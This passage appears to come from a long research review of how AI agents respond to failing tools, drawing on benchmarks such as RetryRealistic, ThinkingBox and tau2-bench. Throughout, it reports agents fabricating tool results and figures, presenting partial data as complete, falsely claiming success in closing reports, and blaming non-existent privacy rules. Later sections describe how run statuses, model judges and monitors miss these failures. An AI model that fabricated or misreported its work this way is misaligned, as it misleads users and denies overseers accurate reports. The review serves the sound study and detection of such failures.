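The three explicit errors call for different responses, since an agent can retry after a timeout but needs a new plan when a tool disappears. Still, their rates were almost identical, between 91.2 and 91.6 percent. Timing doesn't explain the gap between errors and wrong values, because timeouts and corrupted values both typically arrived at the agent's second step.

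The 26.8 percent is important for reading the other two figures. If agents object to more than a quarter of sound results, some of their objections to corrupted results would have occurred anyway. Suppose these background objections are equally common in every condition and independent of the fault. If *d* is the share of trials in which the corrupted value itself would provoke a reaction, then

0.588 = 0.268 + (1 − 0.268) × *d*

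which gives a *d* of about 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors. This is a rough adjustment, but it suggests that the agents missed a plausible wrong value more often than they caught it.

Models could catch some silent failures because the tool's output contradicted the rest of the task. For example, a fuel level might exceed the tank's capacity, or a list might be shorter than it was a few steps earlier. A wrong account balance gives no such clue when there is nothing to compare it with.

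The judge's labels matched Kraishan's own in 85.9 percent of 92 trials, a kappa of 0.69 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). That is high enough to support a gap of 32 points but not small differences between models. The judge's labels were also based only on the agent's words, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as having missed it.

### Why recovery needs a fault-free baseline

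Kraishan also measured recovery, or whether the agent still got the environment into the right state. A trial counted as recovered only if every public field of the environment matched the result of a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. This is fairer than comparing with the official solution, which would attribute a model's failure to the fault even if the model could never do the task.

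But the models' outputs vary from run to run, so even two fault-free runs can end in different states. Their end states matched in only 63.3 percent of cases overall, 84.4 percent for the ordinary Claude model and 41.7 percent for three of the other five. Recovery rates therefore have to be compared with 63.3 percent rather than 100.

| Fault | Runs that ended in the reference state |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
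| Corrupted value | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Four in ten runs with a single timeout ended in a different state, but so did nearly as many runs without any fault, and the difference of 3.7 points could be chance. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. After the other faults, the tools worked normally again, so the agent could repeat or correct its call. When a tool is missing, retrying doesn't help, and the agent has to find another way to do the job.

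In Kraishan's test of corrupted values, an agent could tell a customer the wrong balance and still count as recovered, because the software changed only what the agent read and left the environment as a successful call would have left it. Kraishan didn't test actions that falsely report success, such as the shop's refund call 13, where the tool returned "ok" but no refund took place. The 60.4 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would correct that kind of failure.

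It's also unclear how much noticing a fault helps an agent recover. For a given type of fault, agents that treated the result as a problem recovered somewhat more often. But when Kraishan also accounted for which model was running, the association weakened and could have been due to chance. The models that notice more faults may be better at recovering for other reasons.

### Reacting to an error and reporting it

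The 91.3 percent and the 0.0 percent measure different things. Kraishan measured whether the agent reacted when the result arrived, while Sethi and colleagues measured what the model told the user at the end. The two figures therefore don't show that agents hide about 9 percent of errors in one experiment and none in the other.

Suppose call 13 times out, and the shop's agent writes that the provider isn't responding and moves on to the next order. Kraishan's judge would count the error as noticed, but the run would still be a false success if the agent's closing report claimed 40 refunds. Another agent might write nothing after call 13 but list it as failed in the closing report. That agent would have missed the error by Kraishan's measure, even though its report was honest by Sethi and colleagues' measure.

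The tasks differ too. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, the conversation contains little besides the failed lookup, so the model has little else to report. The shop's agent has to summarise 40 calls, twelve of which failed some minutes earlier. A model that reports one timeout might still lose track of twelve in a long run, and neither experiment tested this. The 0.0 percent is good evidence that a model will report an error directly after receiving it, but much weaker evidence that it will do so in the final report of a long task.

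### Newer models and live services

Both experiments used simulated tools and mostly small or older models, so they leave open whether better models still have the problem. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. The faults are either explicit, such as an HTTP 404 error, or implicit, meaning a well-formed response with wrong content. Each kind can be temporary or permanent. An agent recovers by retrying, switching to another tool or, if no route is left, stopping.

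Even when the prompt warned of tool failures, every model recovered less often from implicit faults, which give no error message, than from explicit ones, which do. The recovery rate averaged 37 points lower for implicit faults. Temporary faults are the most informative because a retry fixes them with or without an error message. Agents recovered from 81 percent of the explicit temporary faults and about 28 percent of the implicit ones, and most of that difference must come from failing to realise that a retry was needed. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of tasks when nothing went wrong, 49 percent with temporary explicit faults and under 6 percent with temporary implicit ones.

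*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found the same weakness in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. In one fault, the service ignored a condition and returned the wrong count with a success status. Across all the faults, the three GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong count in 59.0, 62.3 and 89.4 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest error rate, although it was the most accurate when the service worked, at 98.6 percent.

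This test is harder than the others because the response contains only a number, and repeating the call returns the same one. The agent could detect the fault only by sending a different query. An error message may also work less well if it comes with an answer that looks usable. When Dip and colleagues attached a warning to the suspect count, seven open-weight models still gave wrong answers in most runs on average. This fits Sethi and colleagues' table, where the model was most honest when the payload contained nothing to copy.

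Evidence from live services is scarcer. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) connected twelve models to commercial APIs through Monid, a company they are affiliated with. One people-search service had a department filter, but its documentation gave only one example of an accepted value, "executive". The models filled in reasonable words such as "engineering". The service didn't recognise them and returned zero results with a success status. No service was down, but an outage that ends in an empty list would look the same to a model.

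Of 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried a different value in 11 (12 percent), and none of those attempts recovered any records. In 41 percent of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, often with some qualification. In another 12 percent, it invented a figure. One model answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after the tool had returned nothing.

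## How bad tool data becomes a confident answer

An agent can give a badly wrong answer without inventing any figures. Kaynar and colleagues describe a run where an agent had to total the revenue in a set of records. The tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the correct total was $48,750.

### Silent ingestion, step by step

The error builds up in five steps:

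1. The agent requests the revenue rows, and the tool returns half of them with a success status.
2. The data look plausible. The rows have the expected form, and nothing marks the point where the list stops short.
3. The agent doesn't repeat the call, count the rows or look for another source.
4. It adds up the figures it has, and $32,000 is the correct sum of those figures.
5. It reports that sum as the total for all rows.

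Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives and bases its answer on it. The result is a fabrication because no tool output supports $32,000 as the total for all rows. The arithmetic is right, and only the word "all" is false. Someone who traced the figure back to the tool's output would find every number behind it, whereas the invented account balance of $4,182.30 had no source in any tool output.

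The agent could have caught the error by querying the database for its total row count and comparing that with the number of rows it had received. It had no particular reason to check, because nothing in the half of the list it received showed that the rest was missing.

### The testbed

Kaynar and colleagues wanted to know how often this happens compared with other kinds of failure. They built RetryRealistic, a sandbox in which agents use eight tools to work with files, run shell commands, query databases, make web requests and do arithmetic. The web server is a local stand-in, but the files and databases are real, so an agent that tries to read a file without permission gets the operating system's own error message.

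The sandbox has 30 tasks, each requiring a minimum of between two and seven tool calls. Software between the agent and its tools makes a chosen call fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, and each retry has a 50 percent chance of success. The other six are permanent, so the agent has to either find another route, which every task provides, or report that the data are unavailable.

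Four agents attempted the tasks: Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B (older open-weight models from Meta), DeepSeek-V4 (a reasoning model) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models). Each agent ran every combination of task and fault three times, which gave 525 faulted runs per agent and 2,100 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 judged every final answer against the known correct one and marked it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

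| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of runs that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how each agent fails. Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek, but about half of its failures were fabrications, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's. Someone choosing between the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference. The smallest model fabricated most often overall, but it reported failure in more than half of its runs.

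### Partial data against refused access

The differences between faults were larger than those between most of the agents.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of runs that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
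| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
| Script exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

Each of the four agents fabricated most often when it received partial data, and even DeepSeek did so in 27.2 percent of these runs. Across all four, partial data led to fabrication more than twice as often as any other fault. Malformed output and denied permission led to fabrication at similar rates overall, but agents usually found a correct answer after malformed output and almost never after a denial. Among the runs that went wrong, malformed output therefore led to fabrication more than twice as often as denied permission.

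The 78.1 percent honest failure rate for denied permission partly reflects a sandbox rule that stopped agents from changing file permissions themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that rule, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2 percent.

The 38.3 percent may understate the effect of partial data. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, it changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row, but those runs still count in the total. If none of them ended in fabrication, the rate among the runs with damaged data would be about 56 percent, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

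On the other hand, when an agent stated a wrong value as fact, the judge marked it as fabricated, even if the mistake had nothing to do with the fault. The agents also did every task with no fault present, but the paper doesn't report how often they were wrong in those runs. The 6.1 percent for locked databases suggests that ordinary mistakes are not the main source of the 38.3 percent, though the two figures come from different tasks.

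Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. In their data, fault type accounts for 6.1 percent of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the model accounts for 3.8 percent. These figures support their conclusion, but most of the variation comes from neither factor, and a different set of four models could change the ratio.

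A larger test, *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), supports this. It ran seven models on 15,456 cases in which the tool's description, the user's request, the tool's output or the running environment was disturbed. Disturbing the tool's output hurt performance most. The benchmark scores whether the model uses the tool correctly, so it shows where agents fail but not whether they admit it.

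### Swapping the payload

The fault table alone can't show that partial data cause fabrication, because different faults affected different tools and tasks. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the same call failed at the same point in the same task, and only the payload changed. The tool returned either a misleading part of the data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data were unavailable. Each version covered 27 tasks, with four agents and three runs per task.

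| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Replacing partial data with a denial cut fabrication by 19.2 points. The tasks and agents were the same, so ordinary mistakes can't easily explain the difference. This is the study's strongest evidence that the content of the payload affects fabrication.

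The denial raised the share of correct answers by 18.5 points, but the rate of honest failure barely changed. Correct answers presumably rose because an agent told it has no data looks for another source, and these tasks always had one. In a system without a second source, a denial could help only by producing more honest failures, and this experiment doesn't test whether it would.

Like the partial data, the empty result came without an error, yet its fabrication rate was only 3.8 points higher than the denial's. Most of the harm therefore came from giving the agent partial data to build on. This agrees with Sethi and colleagues, whose main model was far more likely to pass on a redacted or corrupted value than to invent one when the payload contained none.

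The size of the effect depends on the model. DeepSeek fabricated answers in 25 percent of runs when the tool returned partial data and in none when the tool denied the request. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, the rates were 37 and 33 percent, so a clear refusal from the tool reduced fabrication only slightly.

### Few fabrications follow repeated retries

Another explanation for fabrication is that agents crack under failure. An agent repeats a broken call, its context fills with error messages, its 20 permitted steps run down, and it finally makes something up. If this were the usual path, fabrication would rise with the number of retries. Kaynar and colleagues found the reverse for permanent faults:

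| Retries of the same visibly failing call | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The table exaggerates the contrast. A call that returns partial or malformed data doesn't visibly fail, so runs with these faults always fall into the first row, and one of these faults leads to fabrication more often than any other. Without those runs, the first row has roughly 670 runs and a fabrication rate of about 14 percent, modestly higher than the rate of about 9 percent for two or more retries. For denied permission and required logins, the paper reports rates of 11 to 15 percent regardless of the number of retries.

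Fabrication doesn't become more common with more retries, so the retry data still count against the idea that repeated failures cause agents to fabricate. The data are weaker evidence that retrying makes an agent honest, because an agent that has tried a permanently broken call three times usually has no data to misreport.

For partial and malformed data, Kaynar and colleagues counted every repeat of the affected call. In 554 of 609 runs (91 percent), the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8 percent of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The 91 percent is not a rate of silent ingestion, because it includes runs in which the agent repeated the call once, the fault changed nothing, or the agent reached the correct answer anyway. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps. In this sandbox, a second call also returned damaged data, so a repeat alone would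 not have supplied the missing rows.

### Does reasoning help?

If silent ingestion is a failure to stop and question the data, reasoning before acting should reduce it, but the evidence conflicts. When Kaynar and colleagues reran their experiment without chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. It rose for every agent and every fault, and with partial data it went from 38 to 52 percent.

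The share of correct answers was almost the same, at 45.5 percent against 45.6, so honest failures must have fallen by about eight points. Written reasoning didn't help these agents find more correct answers, but it made them less likely to state a wrong one when they had no good answer.

Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same family, on the same tasks and faults. Over 450 pairs, the reasoning models treated the faulty result as a problem 9.3 points less often. They also changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about equally often. The two studies differ in more than their results:

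| | Kaynar and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Whether the same model writes out its reasoning | Whether the model is a reasoning model or its ordinary sibling |
| What the judge scores | The final answer, against the known correct one | The agent's words straight after the faulty result |
| Faults in the pooled figure | Nine types, including partial data | Four types, three of which give an explicit error |
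| Main result | 8.3 points more fabrication without reasoning | 9.3 points less noticing in reasoning models |

Both results can be true. Kraishan's system prompt told every agent to work step by step, so the ordinary models could also reason in writing before each call. That study therefore compares some reasoning with more, while Kaynar and colleagues compare some with none. A short written check may catch bad data, and a longer one may catch no more than the short one does.

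The reasoning models may also have noticed problems without mentioning them, which would count as a miss. Their higher rate of changed actions fits this explanation. Kraishan suggests another, that extra deliberation helps a model find a different action more than it helps it check a returned value. The data don't show which is right.

The 9.3-point gap also rests on only three pairs of models. The gap was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's gap could be due to chance, and Claude's disappeared under one reasonable way of analysing the data. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

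The experiment that removed chain of thought is better evidence on the narrower question of whether an agent should reason before it acts, because it held the model constant and scored the answers that users would read. Kraishan's comparison is relevant to choosing which model to buy, but it doesn't support picking a family's reasoning model in the belief that it will handle bad data more carefully.

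### Inventing a result after a visible error

Agents can also report falsely after an explicit error. In the payload swap, 16.0 percent of runs with an explicit denial ended in fabrication, while the main model Sethi and colleagues tested gave no false reports after an explicit error under its deployment prompt. The tasks explain part of the difference. After a denial, an agent in RetryRealistic can continue with other tools and reach a wrong answer, which also counts as fabrication. Results also vary by agent, since DeepSeek never fabricated after a denial in the payload swap.

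*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects bug reports of similar behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent. One report describes the model inventing tool output, and even an instruction from the user, after part of a batch of parallel calls had been cancelled or seemed to return nothing. Another describes it making up results before parallel tasks had finished. In both cases, some of the results the model had requested were missing from its context when it wrote its next message. The reports had 15 and 11 reactions from other users in early June 2026, which suggests that these were not isolated experiences but doesn't show how often they occur.

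A model can cite a tool that never ran. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) found that two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, made no valid tool calls on tasks that needed them. In several cases they still named a tool as their source and gave plausible values. For Mistral, the software that reads the model's output may have failed to recognise its calls. If so, that software failed first, and the model then wrote as if its request had gone through.

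### Blaming a policy that does not exist

In Singh's experiment, only one of 396 responses (0.25 percent) gave a false reason for withholding an answer. The requests were routine, such as for a customer's profile or a patient's allergies, and neither the prompt nor the tool descriptions mentioned any restriction on access.

Singh then added an instruction to the system prompt to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information. The number rose for all four models, reaching a total of 15 of 380 responses, or 3.95 percent. In one response, an agent looked up a patient's allergies, received no usable data and blamed "privacy and security protocols". Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records, and the rest involved contracts, user profiles or staff records. None involved stock levels or transactions.

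The increase is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is less clear. The new wording was an instruction that a model could reasonably take to cover medical records. Singh didn't test the same prompt with working tools. If the models would also refuse to share records that arrived intact, the empty payload did not prompt the refusals. That test would show how many of the 15 were excuses for a failure and how many were cautious readings of the prompt.

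Sethi and colleagues found that false refusals were also rare, at no more than 1.74 percent of responses to requests within the tool's declared purpose. They matter mainly because they give the people who read them no reason to check whether the tool is down. If the records service is down and a nurse gets a privacy refusal, the nurse may ask for more access rights or give up, and an administrator who reviews the log will see an agent that seems to be following the rules.

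### How often models ignore or invent the output of working tools

Some false reports would occur even if tools never failed. Soni's benchmark measures these with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool works normally but returns a value that differs from the one the model probably memorized, such as an unexpected share price. The model should report the tool's value. A set of fixed rules and two judge models label each response by majority vote.

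| Model | Skipped the tool | Ignored its result | Added invented details | Used the tool correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 47.3% |

Each of the 19 models in the main comparison invented details in 0.1 to 2.4 percent of its responses. All but two, both Llama-3.1 models, ignored the tool's result in at most 5.5 percent of cases. Models skipped the tool much more often, with every model doing so at least 11.8 percent of the time. So when the tool works and the question is simple, most models that call it report what it returned.

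These rates can't be subtracted from those in the fault experiments because the tasks and labels differ. They do suggest that a general tendency to ignore tools is not the main cause of false reports after an outage. Silent ingestion happens because a model does the opposite and relies on whatever the tool returns.

The two habits conflict in testing. Soni rewards a model for accepting a surprising value, because the tool in that benchmark is always right. Kraishan counts the same acceptance as a missed fault when the software has altered the value. A model trained only to defer to its tools could do better on the first test and worse on the second. To do well on both, it would need evidence about whether the tool was working, which a number alone doesn't provide.

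### What developers' system cards measure

Most of the models in these experiments are behind the current frontier, so developers' own tests could help show how newer models behave. AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests at release. The published figures below are closely related to this subject, but none measures how often a model invents a result after a tool call fails.

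The nearest figure concerns tools that the model doesn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes prompts that call for a capability the model lacks. Mythos Preview avoided making things up in 84.8 percent of these cases, compared with 26.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out fake tool calls and results, as if a shell or database had run. But a tool that is plainly missing is a different case from a database that returns only half the rows.

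For the next generation, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a 4.6 percent rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate is relevant to false success because it measures whether the model reports its own work truthfully, but it doesn't isolate cases in which a tool had failed. Despite the improvement, the problem persisted in daily use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5, in which recurring failures included skipping easy checks and presenting guesses as facts.

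The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks, but gives no rate for either. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, because the model more readily obeys instructions to state a falsehood that it judges unlikely to do much harm.

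OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flag count combines different kinds of misbehaviour, so it can't show whether fabricated tool results became rarer. A developer could measure this directly by breaking one tool call in each task and comparing the model's final report with what the tool returned.

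## Why monitoring misses what a crash would reveal

If the shop's refund agent had crashed at call 13, the run would have stopped with 12 refunds issued, and the harness would have logged an error. The program would also have returned a non-zero exit code, which signals to the operating system that it ended abnormally. Someone could have restarted the run from order 13 in the morning, and 28 customers would have waited a few extra hours. In the actual run, the agent worked through all 40 orders and ended normally, with no logged error or non-zero exit code. Twelve customers will stay unpaid until somebody checks.

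### Fail-stop and gray failure

Engineers have long tried to make systems fail by stopping. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. Under Schneider's definition in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, other processors can also detect the halt. Halting keeps bad results from spreading, and detection lets another machine take over. A crash comes close to this ideal, though it can leave half-finished work behind.

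Large systems often fail in less obvious ways than crashing. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They define a gray failure as a state in which at least one application finds a system unhealthy while the system's own health checks find it healthy. For example, the part of a program that handles requests may be stuck while another part keeps sending heartbeats, the regular signals that the program is running. In one type of Azure incident, virtual machines lost their network connections, but their heartbeats travelled by a local route that still worked. Recovery didn't begin until a customer complained. Huang and colleagues attribute most cloud incidents to gray failure, though they base this on their experience and give no count.

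| | Application finds the system healthy | Application finds the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer finds it healthy** | No visible failure | Gray failure |
| **Observer finds it unhealthy** | Early warning | Crash or other obvious failure |

In the refund run, the payments company is the system and the shop's agent is the application. The company probably detected its own two-minute outage, but the agent received "ok" and detected no failure. In the table, this would be an early warning, which Huang and colleagues regard as the good kind of mismatch because engineers can make repairs before applications are affected. That assumes an application detects the failures that affect it. Here the refunds had already failed, so the 12 customers would still be unpaid even after the company fully restored its service.

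We can also treat the agent as the system, the shop's monitoring as the observer, and the customers as the application. The run is then an ordinary gray failure, because the monitoring shows it as completed while the customers can see that they have not received their money.

### What each signal measures

The shop could monitor its agent in many ways. If calls 13 to 24 all returned "ok", the usual signals would look like this:

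| Signal | What it measures | Reading for the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code | Whether the program ended normally | 0 (normal) |
| Heartbeat | Whether the protocol server is running | Running |
| HTTP status | Whether the server answered the request | 200 for all 40 calls |
| Error rate | Share of results flagged as errors | 0% |
| Latency | Time taken by each call | Probably normal |
| Call volume | Number of tool calls | 40, as expected |
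| Run status | How the session ended | Succeeded |
| Closing message | What the model wrote | 40 refunds, $2,000 |

Every reading except the last is correct. The first seven describe the software's activity, and none of them counts refunds.

The error rate would have been 30 percent if the protocol server had flagged the 12 failures and the monitor had read the flags. But a server, client or harness can drop the flag before it reaches the monitor, and a monitor that counts only HTTP statuses would show no errors either way.

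Latency is more likely to expose the outage. If a refund usually takes one second, and the server waits eight seconds for the provider before giving up and returning "ok", the 12 calls will be noticeably slower than normal. But a provider that queues requests while its worker is down can respond as quickly as usual, and a refused connection can fail even faster than a real refund completes. An alert for slow calls would miss both.

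Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several measures of health and sending probes that imitate what applications do, but they warn that too many probes can burden an already struggling system. A realistic probe of the refund tool would have to issue a refund and then check that it went through, which is more awkward than checking whether a server is running.

A scheduled agent's run status is the signal most likely to mislead its owner. Claude Code's scheduled tasks, formerly called routines, run saved prompts in the cloud on a schedule. According to Anthropic's documentation in July 2026, a green status meant that the session had started and exited without an infrastructure error, but "does not mean the task in your prompt succeeded."

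By November, Anthropic had reworded the page, but the status still described only how the session ended. A run counts as "Succeeded" if Claude Code didn't report a failure. Missing connector tools, blocked network requests and work that Claude couldn't complete appear in the transcript instead. If the shop's payments connector were missing all night, the run could still be listed as "Succeeded".

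Anthropic advises users to open the run and read the transcript. That would reveal a missing tool, but the transcript contains only an "ok" for call 13, with no refund ID. AgentKit Works' *Why does my scheduled AI agent report success but do nothing?* describes three scheduled jobs that showed a green status for days while writing nothing. The company sells a product for this problem, so its account is only an illustration.

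### How often agents claim success falsely

Advani analysed 9,876 public runs from tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, to find out how often an agent's closing message is wrong. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark compares the final state of its database with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed that test. Advani then labelled the closing messages of the failed runs by searching them for claims of completion, such as "successfully", and for admissions, such as "I cannot". A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5 percent of them.

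| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failed runs | False successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is more useful to an operator, who doesn't know in advance which runs failed. In the airline and retail tasks, about one run in ten ended with a false claim of success.

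In the telecom tasks, the simulated user could also act on the system and check its state, which may have kept the agent from closing a case too early. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain where the user could do this, and it also differs from the other two domains in other ways. The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. It was 13 percent for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a reasoning model.

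A second set of runs came from AppWorld, where agents handle tasks in simulated shopping, payment and email apps. These agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so Advani didn't need to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 75.8 percent had reported success. This is not a general rate for coding agents, because the models were old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder) and Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever reported failure, leaving out runs that stopped without a status.

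These false successes have many possible causes besides outages. An agent can misread a policy, update the wrong record or never attempt the action. Advani's figures therefore measure how often an agent's closing message claims success after a failure, but not how often an outage leads to such a message.

### Model judges and text classifiers

A common way to monitor agents is to have another model read each transcript and judge whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five such judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each gave a verdict and a confidence, which Advani converted into a score for how suspicious the run looked.

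AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well suspicion scores separate false successes from true ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen true success. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true successes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false success scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

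The best result on tau2-bench, across all judges and prompts, was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the transcript without the closing message. The same judge reached 0.632 when it had the full task specification, including the expected actions.

Advani argues that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. Transcripts in which the agent claimed completion received suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than those in which it admitted failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, though, because an agent that admits failure usually has failed. Removing the closing message is a better test. It improved four of the five judges, but none by more than 0.08, so the closing words can account for only part of the problem. The judges are also well behind the current frontier, and newer models may do better.

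The AppWorld results are less informative about judges. Advani reports a best AUROC of 0.54, but the test compared false successes with honest failures. The agent hadn't completed the task in either group, so a perfect judge of completion would give both groups the same verdict and score about 0.5.

On tau2-bench, much simpler programs did better than the judges. They count words and two-word phrases, give less weight to those that appear in most transcripts, and fit a statistical model to labelled examples. Advani tested two of these text classifiers, one linear and one built from decision trees:

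| Test on tau2-bench | AUROC of the two classifiers |
|---|---|
| Tasks absent from the training data | 0.83–0.85 |
| A model family absent from the training data | 0.90–0.91 |
| Trained on airline and tested on retail, or the reverse | 0.67–0.70 |
| Best model judge, for comparison | 0.64 |

The classifiers transfer well to new models, although that test reused the same tasks. They transfer poorly to a new business because they depend on business-specific vocabulary. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the linear classifier recovered to 0.83, while the tree-based one fell to 0.54. A business would therefore have to find about 100 of its own false successes another way before it could train a good detector.

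Advani identified false successes partly by phrases in the closing message, so a classifier could score well just by finding the same phrases. Two checks make it unlikely that the classifiers did only that. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and training on everything except the closing message still gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.

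Advani also reports that when each method flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, the tree-based classifier found 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge found 13 percent. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that about 7 percent of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45 percent of the judge's. Even if the judge had ranked its runs perfectly, flagging a tenth of them could find at most about 22 percent of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence that the classifier is stronger.

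Half of the runs the classifier flagged at that setting were false alarms. That share would be higher where false successes are rarer. If only 1 percent of runs were false successes and the classifier worked equally well, about 12 of every 100 flagged runs would be false successes. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose runs for human review, not as a monitor on its own.

### Clean endings in ThinkingBox

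A newer benchmark shows how often failed runs look normal. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a traveller who asks an agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in.

ThinkingBox has 507 such workflows in retail, travel, insurance, banking support and consulting. An agent works on each through MCP tools, and the test compares the records the agent leaves behind with the correct ones. Every model attempts every workflow 20 times, always from the same starting records.

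Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, asked how many failed runs would pass weaker checks. They examined 79,853 failures by 12 models:

| Check | Failed runs that pass it |
|---|---|
| The run ended cleanly, with a final message and no open question | 84.9% |
| It also made at least one call that changes records | 80.9% |
| Its last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

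A monitor that applied all three checks would have accepted two-thirds of the failures. A run can end cleanly while the agent honestly admits that the work isn't done, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents falsely reported success.

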